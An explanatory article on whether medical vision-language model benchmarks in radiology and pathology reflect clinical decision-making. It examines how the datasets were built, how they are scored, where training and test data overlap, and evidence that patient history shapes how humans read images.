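# Medical image benchmarks for vision-language models: do pathology and radiology scores carry over to clinical questions?

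## What does a medical vision-language model do, and how is it tested?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In medicine, the image is usually an X-ray, a slice from a CT or MRI scan, or a picture of tissue under a microscope, and the text is a question about it. Researchers compare these models mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers. Most of the questions are about a single image. Doctors order images to decide what to do for a patient, which also depends on the patient's history and the hospital's rules. It is unclear whether skill at benchmark questions carries over to these decisions.

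### What radiologists and pathologists produce

Radiologists read X-rays and scans and write reports on them. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* lists what belongs in a report: a description of the findings, a comparison with any earlier examinations, an answer to any specific question from the requesting doctor, and an "impression". The impression gives a diagnosis if the radiologist can make one, or a short list of candidates (a differential diagnosis), and suggests further tests where appropriate. Under the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010), the report goes to the doctor responsible for the patient's follow-up.

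Pathologists examine cells and tissue, typically from a biopsy or an operation. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, their report contains a diagnosis and often describes how the specimen looks to the naked eye. In cancer, the report helps establish how far the disease has spread and therefore which treatments are possible. The American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Pathology Report* describes other details that a surgeon or oncologist will look for, such as whether cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue.

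In both radiology and pathology, one doctor interprets the image and another usually decides on treatment after examining the patient. A model that answers "what should we do?" does part of the second doctor's job as well as the first's.

### From a picture and a question to an answer

Most current VLMs have three parts. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes them in terms that apply to both medical and non-medical models.

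1. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch contains.
2. A projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives the converted patches followed by the words of the question, and produces an answer piece by piece, as a chatbot does.

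In symbols, the encoder E turns an image x into patch vectors V = E(x), and the projector P turns these into Z = P(V). The language model f then assigns a probability to each possible answer a, given the image and the question q:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

The square brackets mean that the image vectors and the question's word vectors, emb(q), are joined end to end in one sequence. The language model then processes both in the same way.

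The three parts can differ greatly in size. In the largest system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the projector has 50 million and the language model has 743 billion. Nearly all of that system is therefore a language model, with the knowledge and tendencies it acquired from text.

The encoder also takes images of a fixed size. MedGemma, a family of medical models from Google, takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, while *OpenMedQ* (2026) shrinks every image to 224 by 224. The language model doesn't receive any fine detail lost when an image is shrunk.

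For training, developers assemble triples of an image, a question and a reference answer. They then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, which over N triples is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ)

The loss falls as the model gives the reference answers higher probability, regardless of how it arrives at them. A shortcut, meaning a cue that lets the model predict the answer without the skill the question is meant to test, lowers the loss just as well as a correct reading of the film.

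### How a general model becomes a medical one

A general-purpose model has usually been trained on far more photographs than X-rays. In *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Lin, Xu and Qin (2025) give this mismatch as the reason developers seldom get the best results from a general model used as it is. Developers usually address it by training the model further on medical image-text pairs. They tend to call this continued pretraining when it is done early and on a large scale. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset.

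*LLaVA-Med* (2023) is an early example, and its training method is still common. The review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) describes two stages. In the first, the developers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 600,000 biomedical images with captions, until the model could reproduce a caption from its image. This stage links visual features to medical words. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on 60,000 images, each with a caption and several rounds of questions and answers, to teach the model to respond to instructions. *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025) uses much the same sequence for microscope slides, with pathology reports in place of captions.

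Retraining every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computation, and Lin and colleagues warn that it may also damage the model's performance on other material. Many teams therefore leave the original parameters unchanged and train small additional matrices beside them, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that *OpenMedQ* also uses.

Google Research and Google DeepMind built MedGemma from Gemma 3, a general model, according to their *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). They first retrained Gemma 3's vision encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. To preserve what the encoder could already do, they kept its original training data in the mix and gave the medical pairs a weight of only 2%. They then continued pretraining the language model so that it could work with the altered encoder, with medical images at 10% of the mixture. Finally, they post-trained the model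 using distillation, in which it learned from a larger model's answers to medical text questions, and reinforcement learning, in which it produced its own answers and received rewards for good ones.

About 32.6 million of the 33 million medical image-text pairs use small patches of pathology slides, and only some 635,000 use any other kind of medical image. The model learned from medical text separately, during post-training, and that text was largely exam questions.

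### Visual question answering and its scores

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about a supplied image. Suppose that the image is a chest X-ray with an opacity, an area whiter than it should be, in the right lower lung. A benchmark can ask about it in three formats:

- **Yes/no:** "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?"
- **Multiple choice:** "Where is the opacity?", with four or five locations to choose from.
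- **Open:** "What abnormality does this film show?", which the model answers in its own words.

Closed formats are simple to score. A program looks for "yes" or "no", or for the letter of the chosen option, and compares it with the reference answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the two agree. *PathOPEN* (Naeem, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of pathology questions, counts a multiple-choice response as wrong if the program cannot interpret it.

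Open answers are harder to score because two correct answers may share few words. One common measure, token F1, combines the share of the model's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. It can give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference is "right lower lobe pneumonia" and the model answers "left lower lobe pneumonia", three of the four words match and the score is 0.75, even though the answer names the wrong lung. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) instead used a second language model to judge each open answer right or wrong against the reference. Human reviewers checked 380 of these judgments and agreed with 90.6% of them. That is accurate enough for ranking models, but any single score can be off by several points.

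Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what score guessing would produce. Blind guessing gets 50% on yes/no questions, 25% with four options and 20% with five, so a score of 60% is 10 points above chance on yes/no questions and 40 points above chance with five options. Naeem and colleagues compare datasets by accuracy above chance because the number of options in their comparison ranges from two to sixteen. This correction still assumes that each answer is correct equally often. In the benchmark that Butsanets and colleagues built, 71.9% of the images are abnormal, so a program that called every image abnormal would be right about 72% of the time when asked whether an image is abnormal. A stricter baseline is image-removed accuracy, the score that the same model gets when testers withhold the picture. Lee and colleagues run this control alongside each of their main benchmark tests.

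Developers also have to keep test questions out of the training data, or a model can score well from memory. They divide a dataset into a training split and a test split, and all questions about one image have to go in the same split, since they are hardly independent. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same split is better still. Google's developers replaced the original splits of VQA-RAD, a widely used radiology dataset, because some images appeared in both. If a model has not trained on the benchmark's own training split, researchers call its result "zero-shot". Such a result is better evidence of general skill, because a model fine-tuned on that split may have learned patterns specific to that dataset.

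### One X-ray, two questions

A 68-year-old comes to a hospital in the evening, and a chest X-ray shows an opacity in the right lower lung. The benchmark question is "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?", and the reference answer is yes. The doctor on duty, however, has to decide whether the patient needs treatment tonight, and with what.

The benchmark question is an image question, since the picture contains, at least in principle, everything needed to answer it. The doctor's is a clinical question, one that somebody asks in order to decide what to do for a particular patient. *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows* (Mishra, Silpasuwanchai and colleagues, 2025) makes a different distinction, between diagnostic and non-diagnostic questions. It classes questions about abnormalities as diagnostic, so the opacity question would fall on the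 useful side of that division. The opacity question is useful, but it is still an image question because it concerns only what the film shows.

Pneumonia is the obvious suspicion, but the film alone cannot confirm it. *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), an American Thoracic Society guideline, requires symptoms and signs as well as an image. If the patient does have pneumonia, antibiotics should be started within four hours of arrival, according to *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to hospital)*, from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

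The choice of drug depends first on how severe the pneumonia is. Doctors estimate severity using their own judgement and the CURB65 score, as defined in NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025). The score gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. The patient gets one point for age, but the X-ray doesn't show whether any of the other four criteria are met.

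The table keeps the film the same and changes what else the doctor knows. The drugs are those that NICE lists for adults.

| What the doctor learns | What follows |
|---|---|
| Fever and cough; no further CURB65 points; no allergies | Usually low severity: probably home, with amoxicillin by mouth |
| The same, but allergic to penicillin | Doxycycline or clarithromycin in place of amoxicillin |
| Confused and breathing 32 times a minute (CURB65 score of 3) | Usually high severity: a hospital bed, with co-amoxiclav plus clarithromycin |
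| The same, but allergic to penicillin | Levofloxacin, or a call to the local microbiologist if that is unsuitable |
| On chemotherapy, with a weakened immune system | Different germs become likely, and the American guideline no longer applies |
| No fever or cough, and the same opacity on a film from last year | Little support for pneumonia; perhaps an old scar, and perhaps no antibiotic at all |

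The choice of antibiotic also depends on the hospital's own guideline. NICE tells doctors to consider local antibiotic resistance, the drugs the patient has had recently and earlier laboratory results. Under American guidance, hospitals should likewise study which bacteria occur locally and validate their own risk factors for resistant ones, according to *Risk factors for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Pseudomonas aeruginosa community-acquired pneumonia*. The answer to the benchmark question is still yes in every row of the table, but the question leaves out at least the symptoms and severity, an earlier film, the state of the immune system, drug allergies and the local guideline.

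Anyone who offers a benchmark score as evidence of clinical ability assumes that a model with a high score on questions like "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" can also competently answer questions like "Does this patient need treatment tonight, and with what?"

A model that overlooks the opacity will probably also get the treatment wrong, so reading the film correctly is part of the larger task. The language model may also know a good deal of medicine already; MedGemma's training included more than 190,000 medical exam questions. But the image questions leave out the allergy, the old film and the guideline, so a score on them can't show whether a model would ask about a penicillin allergy before prescribing the drug.

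The design of a VLM does not impose this limit. In the formula above, q can be any text, and MedGemma accepts up to about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for a long case history. *Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model that receives a reference image along with the current one. Google trained a later version of MedGemma on series of chest X-rays taken over time and on health records (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Testers can already ask a model the doctor's question, but whether a benchmark does so depends on the people who wrote its questions and the material available to them.

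## What do the radiology and pathology datasets ask?

*MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly evaluate medical VLMs on roughly 20 datasets. Seven of the best known cover radiology (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and ReXVQA), pathology (PathVQA and PathMMU) or a mixture of medical images (PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA). Most of their questions are much closer to "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" than to "Does this patient need treatment tonight?", largely because of how the developers obtained them. Clinicians wrote the questions in VQA-RAD and SLAKE. For the other five, a program or a language model generated most of the questions from text or labels that came with the images.

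### Questions that clinicians wrote

VQA-RAD dates from 2018 and is the smallest of the seven. Its 315 images came from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases, according to *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018). They are 107 chest X-rays, 104 single CT or MRI slices of the head and 104 single CT slices of the abdomen. The team took one image per case and excluded any that were too blurred to show individual structures or had arrows or circles on them.

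Fifteen volunteers wrote the questions. All had finished the core rotations of medical school, but most were still in training, and only one was applying to radiology. Their instructions were to phrase each question as they would to a colleague. They could ask anything that had only one correct answer and could be answered from the image alone. They also wrote the reference answers, using captions that described some of the findings. In a second round, they reworded one another's questions and fitted them to templates, which brought the total to 3,515. Many later studies use only the 2,248 free-form and reworded questions.

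A typical VQA-RAD question is "Is the heart enlarged?". Mishra and colleagues list others, such as "Is there gastric fullness?" and "Is this an axial image?". Some of the open questions require more. For example, the reference answer to "What are the hyperdense lesions noted at the edges of the aorta?" is "Calcified atherosclerosis". The median answer is one word long.

While preparing tests for Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini model, Yang, Xu and colleagues counted the 2,248 questions by type (*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, 2024). The largest group, with 800 questions (36%), asks whether something is present in the image, and it supplies 261 of the 735 questions in the team's test split. The next largest group, with 316 questions, asks about position, and 202 questions ask whether something looks abnormal. Another 305 questions, nearly 14%, ask only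 what type of scan the image comes from or in which plane the slice cuts the body.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DrVD-Bench* that doctors seldom need to ask about the type of scan or the plane, because that information often comes with the image file. Such questions are also easy for models. On open questions, the best of the 2018 models that Lau and colleagues tried was right 79% of the time about the scan type and 73% about the plane, but it got none of the questions about abnormalities right. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller drop in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 86% of their questions about basics such as scan type and body region, 66% about anatomy and 41% about lesions. Two models with the same total score on VQA-RAD may therefore differ a good deal in how well they find disease.

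SLAKE has 642 images and 14,028 question-answer pairs, in English and Chinese, according to *Dragonfly* (2024). Physicians annotated them. The images are X-rays, CT slices and MRI slices that other teams had published for other purposes, such as training software to outline organs. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) quotes two of the questions, "What modality is used to take this image?" and "Does the picture contain liver?". Some questions also require general medical knowledge, but not knowledge about the particular patient.

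### Questions generated from captions, labels and reports

Writing questions by hand is slow, so later developers looked for existing text to convert into questions. PathVQA takes its images from pathology textbooks and PEIR, an online teaching library. A program turned the captions into questions, and people then checked the results. *Vision–Language Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imagery* reports 32,799 question-answer pairs on 4,998 images. PathVQA's closed questions are all yes/no, as *MedProb* (2026) notes. For PathMMU, a later pathology set, OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted multiple-choice questions from captioned images, and pathologists reviewed the ones used in the test.

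PMC-VQA applies the same idea to figures from medical journal articles. A language model generated about 227,000 question-answer pairs on 149,000 images from the figure captions. Journal figures often carry arrows, letters and coloured outlines, and *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) treats questions about such marks as a separate category. Identifying what an arrow points to is easier than reading a new scan, where the model must find the abnormality without a mark.

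The correct answers in PMC-VQA are also unevenly distributed across the four options. According to figures in *LiteMedCoT-VL*, the correct option is B or C in 73% of the 152,603 training questions and 62% of the 2,000 test questions. Always choosing C, the most common answer in training, would score 30.5% on the test, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The advantage is small, but a model can learn it without using the images.

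OmniMedVQA builds its questions from existing image labels rather than captions. It converts 73 classification datasets into about 128,000 question-answer items covering 12 types of image. If an X-ray is labeled "pneumonia", then "pneumonia" becomes the right answer and other labels become the wrong ones. This takes little work, but any error in a label becomes an error in the benchmark.

Such errors are common enough to affect scores. Yang and colleagues examined MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays labeled by software that scanned the radiologists' reports. They used a language model to flag labels that looked wrong, and radiologists then reviewed the 1,378 flagged labels. Only 19% were correct. The unflagged labels are presumably much more accurate, so this figure is not an estimate of the overall error rate. Still, when the team scored the same Med-Gemini model against the corrected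 labels, its result for consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material) rose from 79.5 to 82.0.

ReXVQA (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of the seven. It has about 696,000 questions by the paper's estimate, and exactly 694,841 in the published version, on 160,000 chest X-ray studies, where a study is the set of images from one examination. The X-rays and their reports come from routine work in four US health systems. This is an advantage over textbooks and teaching archives, whose editors favour clear examples.

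The developers gave each report to GPT-4o, which rewrote it as bullet points and then turned the bullet points into questions with four options. They kept the X-rays out of this process on purpose, to stop GPT-4o from inventing findings that it thought it saw. The questions cover five skills:

| Skill | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Recognising that a finding is absent | 36.5% |
| Recognising that a finding is present | 36.1% |
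| Choosing among possible diagnoses | 20.9% |
| Locating a finding | 6.1% |
| Judging measurements and shapes | 0.4% |

The correct answer to one question is mild scarring at the base of the left lung. Radiology residents chose it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5 chose fluid around the lung or consolidation. The difference matters for treatment, because an old scar usually needs none and consolidation may well be pneumonia.

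A radiologist checked an early sample of 120 questions. More than one option was correct in 10.8% of them, and 3.3% mentioned findings that the report did not contain. Another 6.7% referred to a comparison with an earlier film. The developers revised their instructions to GPT-4o and removed all of these. A later study that used 300 questions found only two errors.

Removing the comparisons was reasonable, because a model given images from only one date can't determine whether something has grown. But comparison is a routine part of a radiologist's job. Pal and colleagues themselves give "has the hilar enlargement progressed?" as an example of what reading a chest X-ray involves. (The hilum is the area where the large vessels and airways enter the lung.) The American College of Radiology lists comparison with earlier examinations among the contents of a report.

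### From a patient to a test item

The VQA-RAD question "Is the heart enlarged?" is about an image that a doctor had some reason to order for a patient. The table shows the steps that came after that order.

| Step | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor orders the image | The reason for the test, the patient's history, earlier images and, in time, the outcome | Nothing yet |
| A contributor writes the case up for MedPix | Selected images and a text for teaching | Images that the contributor did not select |
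| The developers choose one image | A single picture with a caption | The other views or slices, any earlier images and the story of the case |
| A volunteer writes the question | "Is the heart enlarged?" and "Yes" | Every question that the picture alone can't settle |
| A tester runs the model | The picture and the question | The caption |

The reference answer is "yes" whenever the heart is large, but the doctor who ordered the image probably wanted to know more than that. The finding may change nothing if the heart has been the same size for ten years, but it may be urgent if the heart was normal last month and the patient is now short of breath.

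VQA-RAD omits treatment decisions by design. Lau and colleagues wanted questions about what an image shows. They considered using questions from medical examinations but decided that most were unsuitable, because they often require knowledge of epidemiology or of the next step in treatment.

The reference answers also leave out what later happened to the patient. In VQA-RAD the reference answer is the judgement of a volunteer who had seen the caption, and in ReXVQA it comes from the radiologist's report. If a radiologist reported a scar and a biopsy two years later found cancer, the benchmark would still count "scar" as correct and mark down a model that had answered "tumour". A score on such questions measures agreement with whoever read the image at the time. That reading is usually close to the truth, but the score can't show that a model detects something that readers miss.

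Pathology items leave out different parts of the clinical task than radiology items do. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes from a patient with breast cancer to learn whether the cancer has spread. A laboratory cuts and stains the tissue, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope or as a digital scan called a whole-slide image. CAMELYON16 is a collection of such scans, which Yang and colleagues used to train and test Med-Gemini. They cut small square patches out of the slides and gave each patch a caption, such as "Lymph node section on histopathology demonstrating features of metastatic carcinoma". In the test, the answer is either "tumour" or "non-tumour".

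The oncologist needs to know how many nodes contain cancer and how large the deposits are, since both affect treatment. Neither is visible in the patch. The patch also comes without slides of the original tumour, which the pathologist could compare with the cells in the node, and without any record of what treatment the patient received and how well it worked.

### What a single slice or a cropped field leaves out

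Reducing a CT scan to a single picture discards nearly all of its data. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of Med-Gemini on complete scans, with slices spaced 1.4 millimetres apart. At that spacing, a scan covering 40 centimetres of the body has about 285 slices, and VQA-RAD would include only one.

Radiologists often need the neighbouring slices to identify a finding. A small bright circle in the lung may be a nodule or a blood vessel crossing the slice at a right angle. The two can look identical on one slice, so a radiologist scrolls up and down to see whether the circle continues from slice to slice, as a vessel would, or ends, as a nodule would. The full scan also shows how far a mass extends, whether it touches the organ next to it and whether there is a second one elsewhere.

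MedPix images also lose information because they are stored as JPGs, which have 256 shades of grey, whereas Yang and colleagues kept a range of about 2,000 density values for each point in a CT scan. With the full range, a radiologist can change the display settings to see first the lungs and then the bones in detail on the same slice, but a JPG is saved with one setting already chosen.

Cutting pathology images into patches causes an equivalent loss. The patches for Med-Gemini were 256 pixels wide, at 0.5, 1 or 2 thousandths of a millimetre per pixel, so each covered an area of tissue between about an eighth of a millimetre and half a millimetre wide. A piece of tissue 15 millimetres square would fill more than 13,000 patches at the finest setting. A patch shows the shape of individual cells well, but it can't show how close a tumour comes to the edge of the specimen, which the surgeon wants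 to know.

Cropping also means the model doesn't have to search for the abnormality. Whoever picks a slice for a teaching case knows the diagnosis and picks one that shows it. In the pathology data, Yang and colleagues used the annotators' outlines of the tumour to sample about as many tumour patches as normal ones. On a real slide, the only cancer may be a cluster of cells in a handful of patches among thousands. A program that wrongly calls 1% of normal patches cancerous would do very well on the balanced patches, but it would raise more than 100 false alarms on the 15-millimetre piece of tissue.

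Lau and colleagues acknowledged that real imaging often produces stacks of images, but said they wanted to start with something simple. Models can now process these stacks, but the best-known benchmarks still use single images. Med-Gemini's 3D version, for example, takes in a CT scan slice by slice, much as other models take in the frames of a video.

### Sets that include the patient's story

Some benchmarks restore part of the patient's history by using vignettes, short written cases edited to keep what a reader needs to answer. Two sets come from image cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 743 NEJM and 1,141 JAMA items, each pairing a multiple-choice question with one or more images from radiology, pathology, dermatology or another field. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 questions, of which 1,199 concern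 diagnosis, 448 treatment and 353 basic science. More than a fifth are therefore about what to do for a patient, which VQA-RAD does not cover.

A vignette is still easier to work with than a patient. Its editor has left out irrelevant complaints, included the laboratory result that matters and made sure that one option is best. It also states facts, such as a penicillin allergy, that a doctor in an emergency department would have to ask about. The amount of text varies, and Gu and colleagues identified 175 NEJM items whose text contains almost no clues, with questions as short as "What is the diagnosis?". Those items are closer in form to VQA-RAD, though the diagnosis is usually much harder.

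### How clinicians rated the benchmarks

Gu and colleagues also asked three board-certified clinicians to rate what each benchmark tests. Their rubric has ten axes, five for reasoning and five for the use of the image, each scored from 1 to 3. The team took the median rating on each axis.

| Axis | A score of 1 means | A score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | One step, such as naming an organ | A differential diagnosis or reasoning in stages |
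| Clinical context | None | A full scenario with history and laboratory results |
| Time or sequence | Change over time is irrelevant | Change over time is essential |
| Uncertainty | None | The answer requires hedging among several possibilities |
| Impact on decisions | Trivia or simple description | The answer guides diagnosis or treatment |
| Solvable from text alone | Yes | No, the image is essential |
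| Visual detail | A glance is enough | Expert-level detail, such as a subtle lesion |
| Spatial understanding | Location is irrelevant | Exact location is critical |
| Sensitivity to image quality | Slight changes make no difference | Subtle differences matter |
| Several views or dates | No comparison | Comparison is critical |

The clinicians agreed well. Gu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.67 for visual detail to 0.90 for whether the text alone is enough, and was 0.86 for clinical context.

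The team then placed the benchmarks on a map with reasoning on one side and visual demands on the other. They give the number of benchmarks as six in one passage and nine in another, but they describe the positions of six:

- **NEJM:** high on both reasoning and visual demands.
- **JAMA:** substantial reasoning, but the text alone is mostly enough to answer.
- **VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and MIMIC-CXR:** dependent on the image, with little reasoning.
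- **OmniMedVQA:** low on both.

On these definitions, "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" would score 1 for reasoning steps and for clinical context, while "Does this patient need treatment tonight, and with what?" would score 3 on nearly all of the reasoning axes. The ratings support the suspicion that VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA contain mostly questions like the first, and they come from clinicians who had no part in writing either dataset. But each rating covers a whole benchmark, so a minority of demanding questions would not show up. PathVQA and PathMMU were also not rated, so the six benchmarks include no dedicated pathology dataset.

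The clinicians' ratings also do not predict which benchmarks models score lowest on. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 80.9% on NEJM and 67.9% on VQA-RAD, although the clinicians considered NEJM far more demanding. The lower score on VQA-RAD therefore does not mean that its questions require more medical knowledge. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the NEJM cases are available online and may have been in GPT-5's training data. Flaws in the VQA-RAD answers may also contribute, since a radiologist working with Yang and colleagues recommended replacing several of its question-answer pairs.

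### Overlap between training and test data

Yang and colleagues found that 202 of the 203 images in VQA-RAD's official test set also appear in its training set. The questions differ between the two sets, although some are rewordings with the same answer. Google's developers replaced the original splits because of the image overlap.

D'Cunha and colleagues point out that developers often include the training portions of well-known benchmarks in a medical VLM's training data. Med-Gemini's training data, for instance, contained 4,919 question-answer pairs from SLAKE and 19,654 from PathVQA. This is allowed because the test portions stay separate, but the model's scores on those benchmarks are no longer zero-shot.

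D'Cunha and colleagues built MMBU to test whether gains on the old benchmarks carry over. They built it from 410 image datasets, leaving out those that developers often use for training, and compared several medical models with the general models they derive from. All the medical models beat their general counterparts on PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On the corresponding parts of MMBU, OctoMed also did better than its general counterpart, MedGemma stayed about level, and both versions of Lingshu did worse.

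D'Cunha and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Familiarity with the benchmarks' training data would produce this pattern, but MMBU also differs from the older sets in its images and questions, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, someone choosing a model can't assume that an improvement on PathVQA, VQA-RAD or SLAKE will carry over to another dataset, even one whose questions are also only about images.

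### The case for narrow questions

One good reason to ask narrow questions anyway is that they take less work to prepare. VQA-RAD took 60 hours of specialists' time, or about a minute per question. A test of treatment decisions needs the patient's record, the earlier images, permission to use them and a panel of doctors to decide on the right treatment, and the doctors may not agree. Narrow questions also tend to have much clearer answers than questions such as "What should we do next?" When pairs of VQA-RAD volunteers answered the same questions, their agreement averaged 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even narrow questions need careful checking, though, since a tenth of those in the early ReXVQA sample had more than one correct option.

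Identifying what a medical image shows is a real skill, and models have not mastered it. In 2025, Butsanets and colleagues found that without options to choose from, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, could name the anatomy in a CT or MRI image 45.4% of the time and the disease 13.6% of the time. Newer and larger models still struggle. In 2026, D'Cunha and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on eight tasks that involve naming or locating what an image shows. Opus 5.5 had the best average, at 45.3%, and GPT-6 Astra got 42.5%. When Opus 5.5 had to name what was in the whole image, it was right 58.0% of the time with options and 32.2% without them. These results are useful to a hospital considering whether to ask such a model about treatment.

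Narrow questions measure perception only if answering them requires the image, and sometimes it doesn't. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-only model on ReXVQA's questions, and it beat every image-reading model in the comparison. When the image is necessary, a narrow test can locate a fault that a broader one would only reveal. If a model recommends no treatment for the 68-year-old with the opacity, it may have missed the opacity, or it may have detected it and misjudged how ill the patient was. Asking "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" is a quick way to find out whether the developer needs to fix the vision encoder or the medical reasoning.

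## Why do human readers of images need the patient's history?

Radiologists normally receive an image with a request form, on which the referring doctor gives the reason for the test and some of the patient's history. A benchmark question such as "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" comes without one. This matters because studies of human readers suggest that reading an image and using the history are only partly separate steps, so testers may not be able to measure the reading on its own and leave a doctor to add the history afterwards. The history often changes what a radiologist sees, usually for the better, and it also changes what a finding means.

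### Reading the same images with and without the history

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies published between 1963 and 2019. In most of them, the same radiologists read the same images twice, usually weeks or months apart, with more clinical information at one reading than at the other. Sixteen studies measured the effect on accuracy, and most found an improvement. The evidence is of moderate quality. The median study scored 4 out of 9 on the review's checklist, only one had a control group, and many used plain X-rays from decades ago.

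Song and colleagues (1992) had eight readers interpret 109 X-rays, once without any history and once with the request form and the patient's chart. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 without the history to 0.84 with it. This measure is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal film as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

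Knowing just where a patient's symptoms are can help doctors read an image correctly. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger's *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs* (1992) tested five radiologists and two emergency doctors on 50 sets of X-rays, 30 with subtle injuries and 20 without. For half of the sets, the readers learned exactly where the patient's symptoms were. Six months later they read all 50 again, with the information switched to the other half, so that neither memory nor practice could favour one condition. They were right in 253 of 350 readings (72.3%) without the location and 281 of 350 (80.3%) with it.

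A more recent study, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (Schön, Sinzig and colleagues, 2022), tested three radiologists on chest and abdominal CT scans of 64 patients with cancer and 20 without. The radiologists first read the scans without the patients' history. At least three months later they read them again with the history from the request form, minus any suspected diagnosis. Accuracy in detecting the original tumour rose from 77% to 87%. The trainee, with one year of experience, improved most, from 70% to 86%. The most experienced reader went from 85% to 92%, a gain that could be due to chance. Specificity (the share of tumour-free patients correctly cleared) went from 92% to 98%, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Results varied by type of cancer, with a large gain for lung cancer and a slight fall for liver cancer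 that could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with the scans may also explain a little of the overall gain, because everyone read them without history first.

Berbaum and colleagues (1994) tested whether the timing of the history matters. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children. The area under the curve was 0.675 with no history, 0.693 when readers got the history after looking at the X-ray, and 0.745 when they got it before. Only history given beforehand made a statistically significant difference. It seems to have helped the readers search the X-ray, which suggests that a doctor can't make up for a missing history by adding it later. A score for reading X-rays without any history may therefore understate what the same reader would find at work.

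### The question on the request form

Radiologists also use the request form to decide what to report. Aubin and colleagues (2010) had six radiologists read the same 79 MRI scans of the neck twice to study how they reported abnormalities of the vertebral arteries, which run up through the neck bones to the brain. The radiologists described these abnormalities in 0% of cases when the request gave only the patient's symptoms, and in 100% when it included a question about the arteries and a definition of what counted as abnormal. We can't tell from this whether they overlooked the abnormalities at first or saw them and thought them irrelevant, but either way the referring doctor would have learned nothing about them.

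Cohen and Ellett (2012) found a similar effect with children's X-rays that showed a feeding tube. The report gave the position of the tube's tip in 134 of 141 cases when the request mentioned a newly placed tube, and in 4 of 13 when it didn't.

A benchmark question such as "Is there an opacity in the right lower lobe?" helps the model considerably by naming both the finding and where to look. A radiologist who receives a form that reads only "unwell, please X-ray" has to decide what to look for.

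Request forms are often incomplete or inaccurate. Lacson and colleagues (2018) compared the forms for 315 scans of the lower back or abdomen with notes by the patients' doctors. In 135 cases (43%), the problems with the form were serious enough that they could have affected the interpretation. This was a judgement about possible effects, not a count of actual errors. Still, a model that receives only the request form would often lack information that the hospital already has.

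### When the history makes no difference, or does harm

Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) found no benefit from the patient's history. Five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays with and without the history, and a group of 20 radiologists set the reference answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly for lung nodules, interstitial disease (a thickening of the lung's supporting tissue) or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The study was larger than most in the review, so its result deserves some weight.

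The kind of history and the kind of finding may explain the disagreement. Cooperstein and colleagues supplied general histories, whereas the emergency X-ray readers learned exactly where to look. In a 1988 study by Berbaum and colleagues, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find complex lesions on chest X-rays but not simple nodules. Mullins and colleagues (2002) studied CT, where an early stroke can be very faint, and MRI. On CT, radiologists detected 52% of strokes when the scan request mentioned a possible stroke and 38% when it did not. On MRI, they detected about 95% either way. A question without any history may therefore be a fair test of a reader when the finding is easy to see. Von Kummer and colleagues (1996) also found no benefit from telling readers of head CT scans which side of the patient's body was weak, but those readers already knew that the patients came from a stroke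 population, which was the most useful part of the history.
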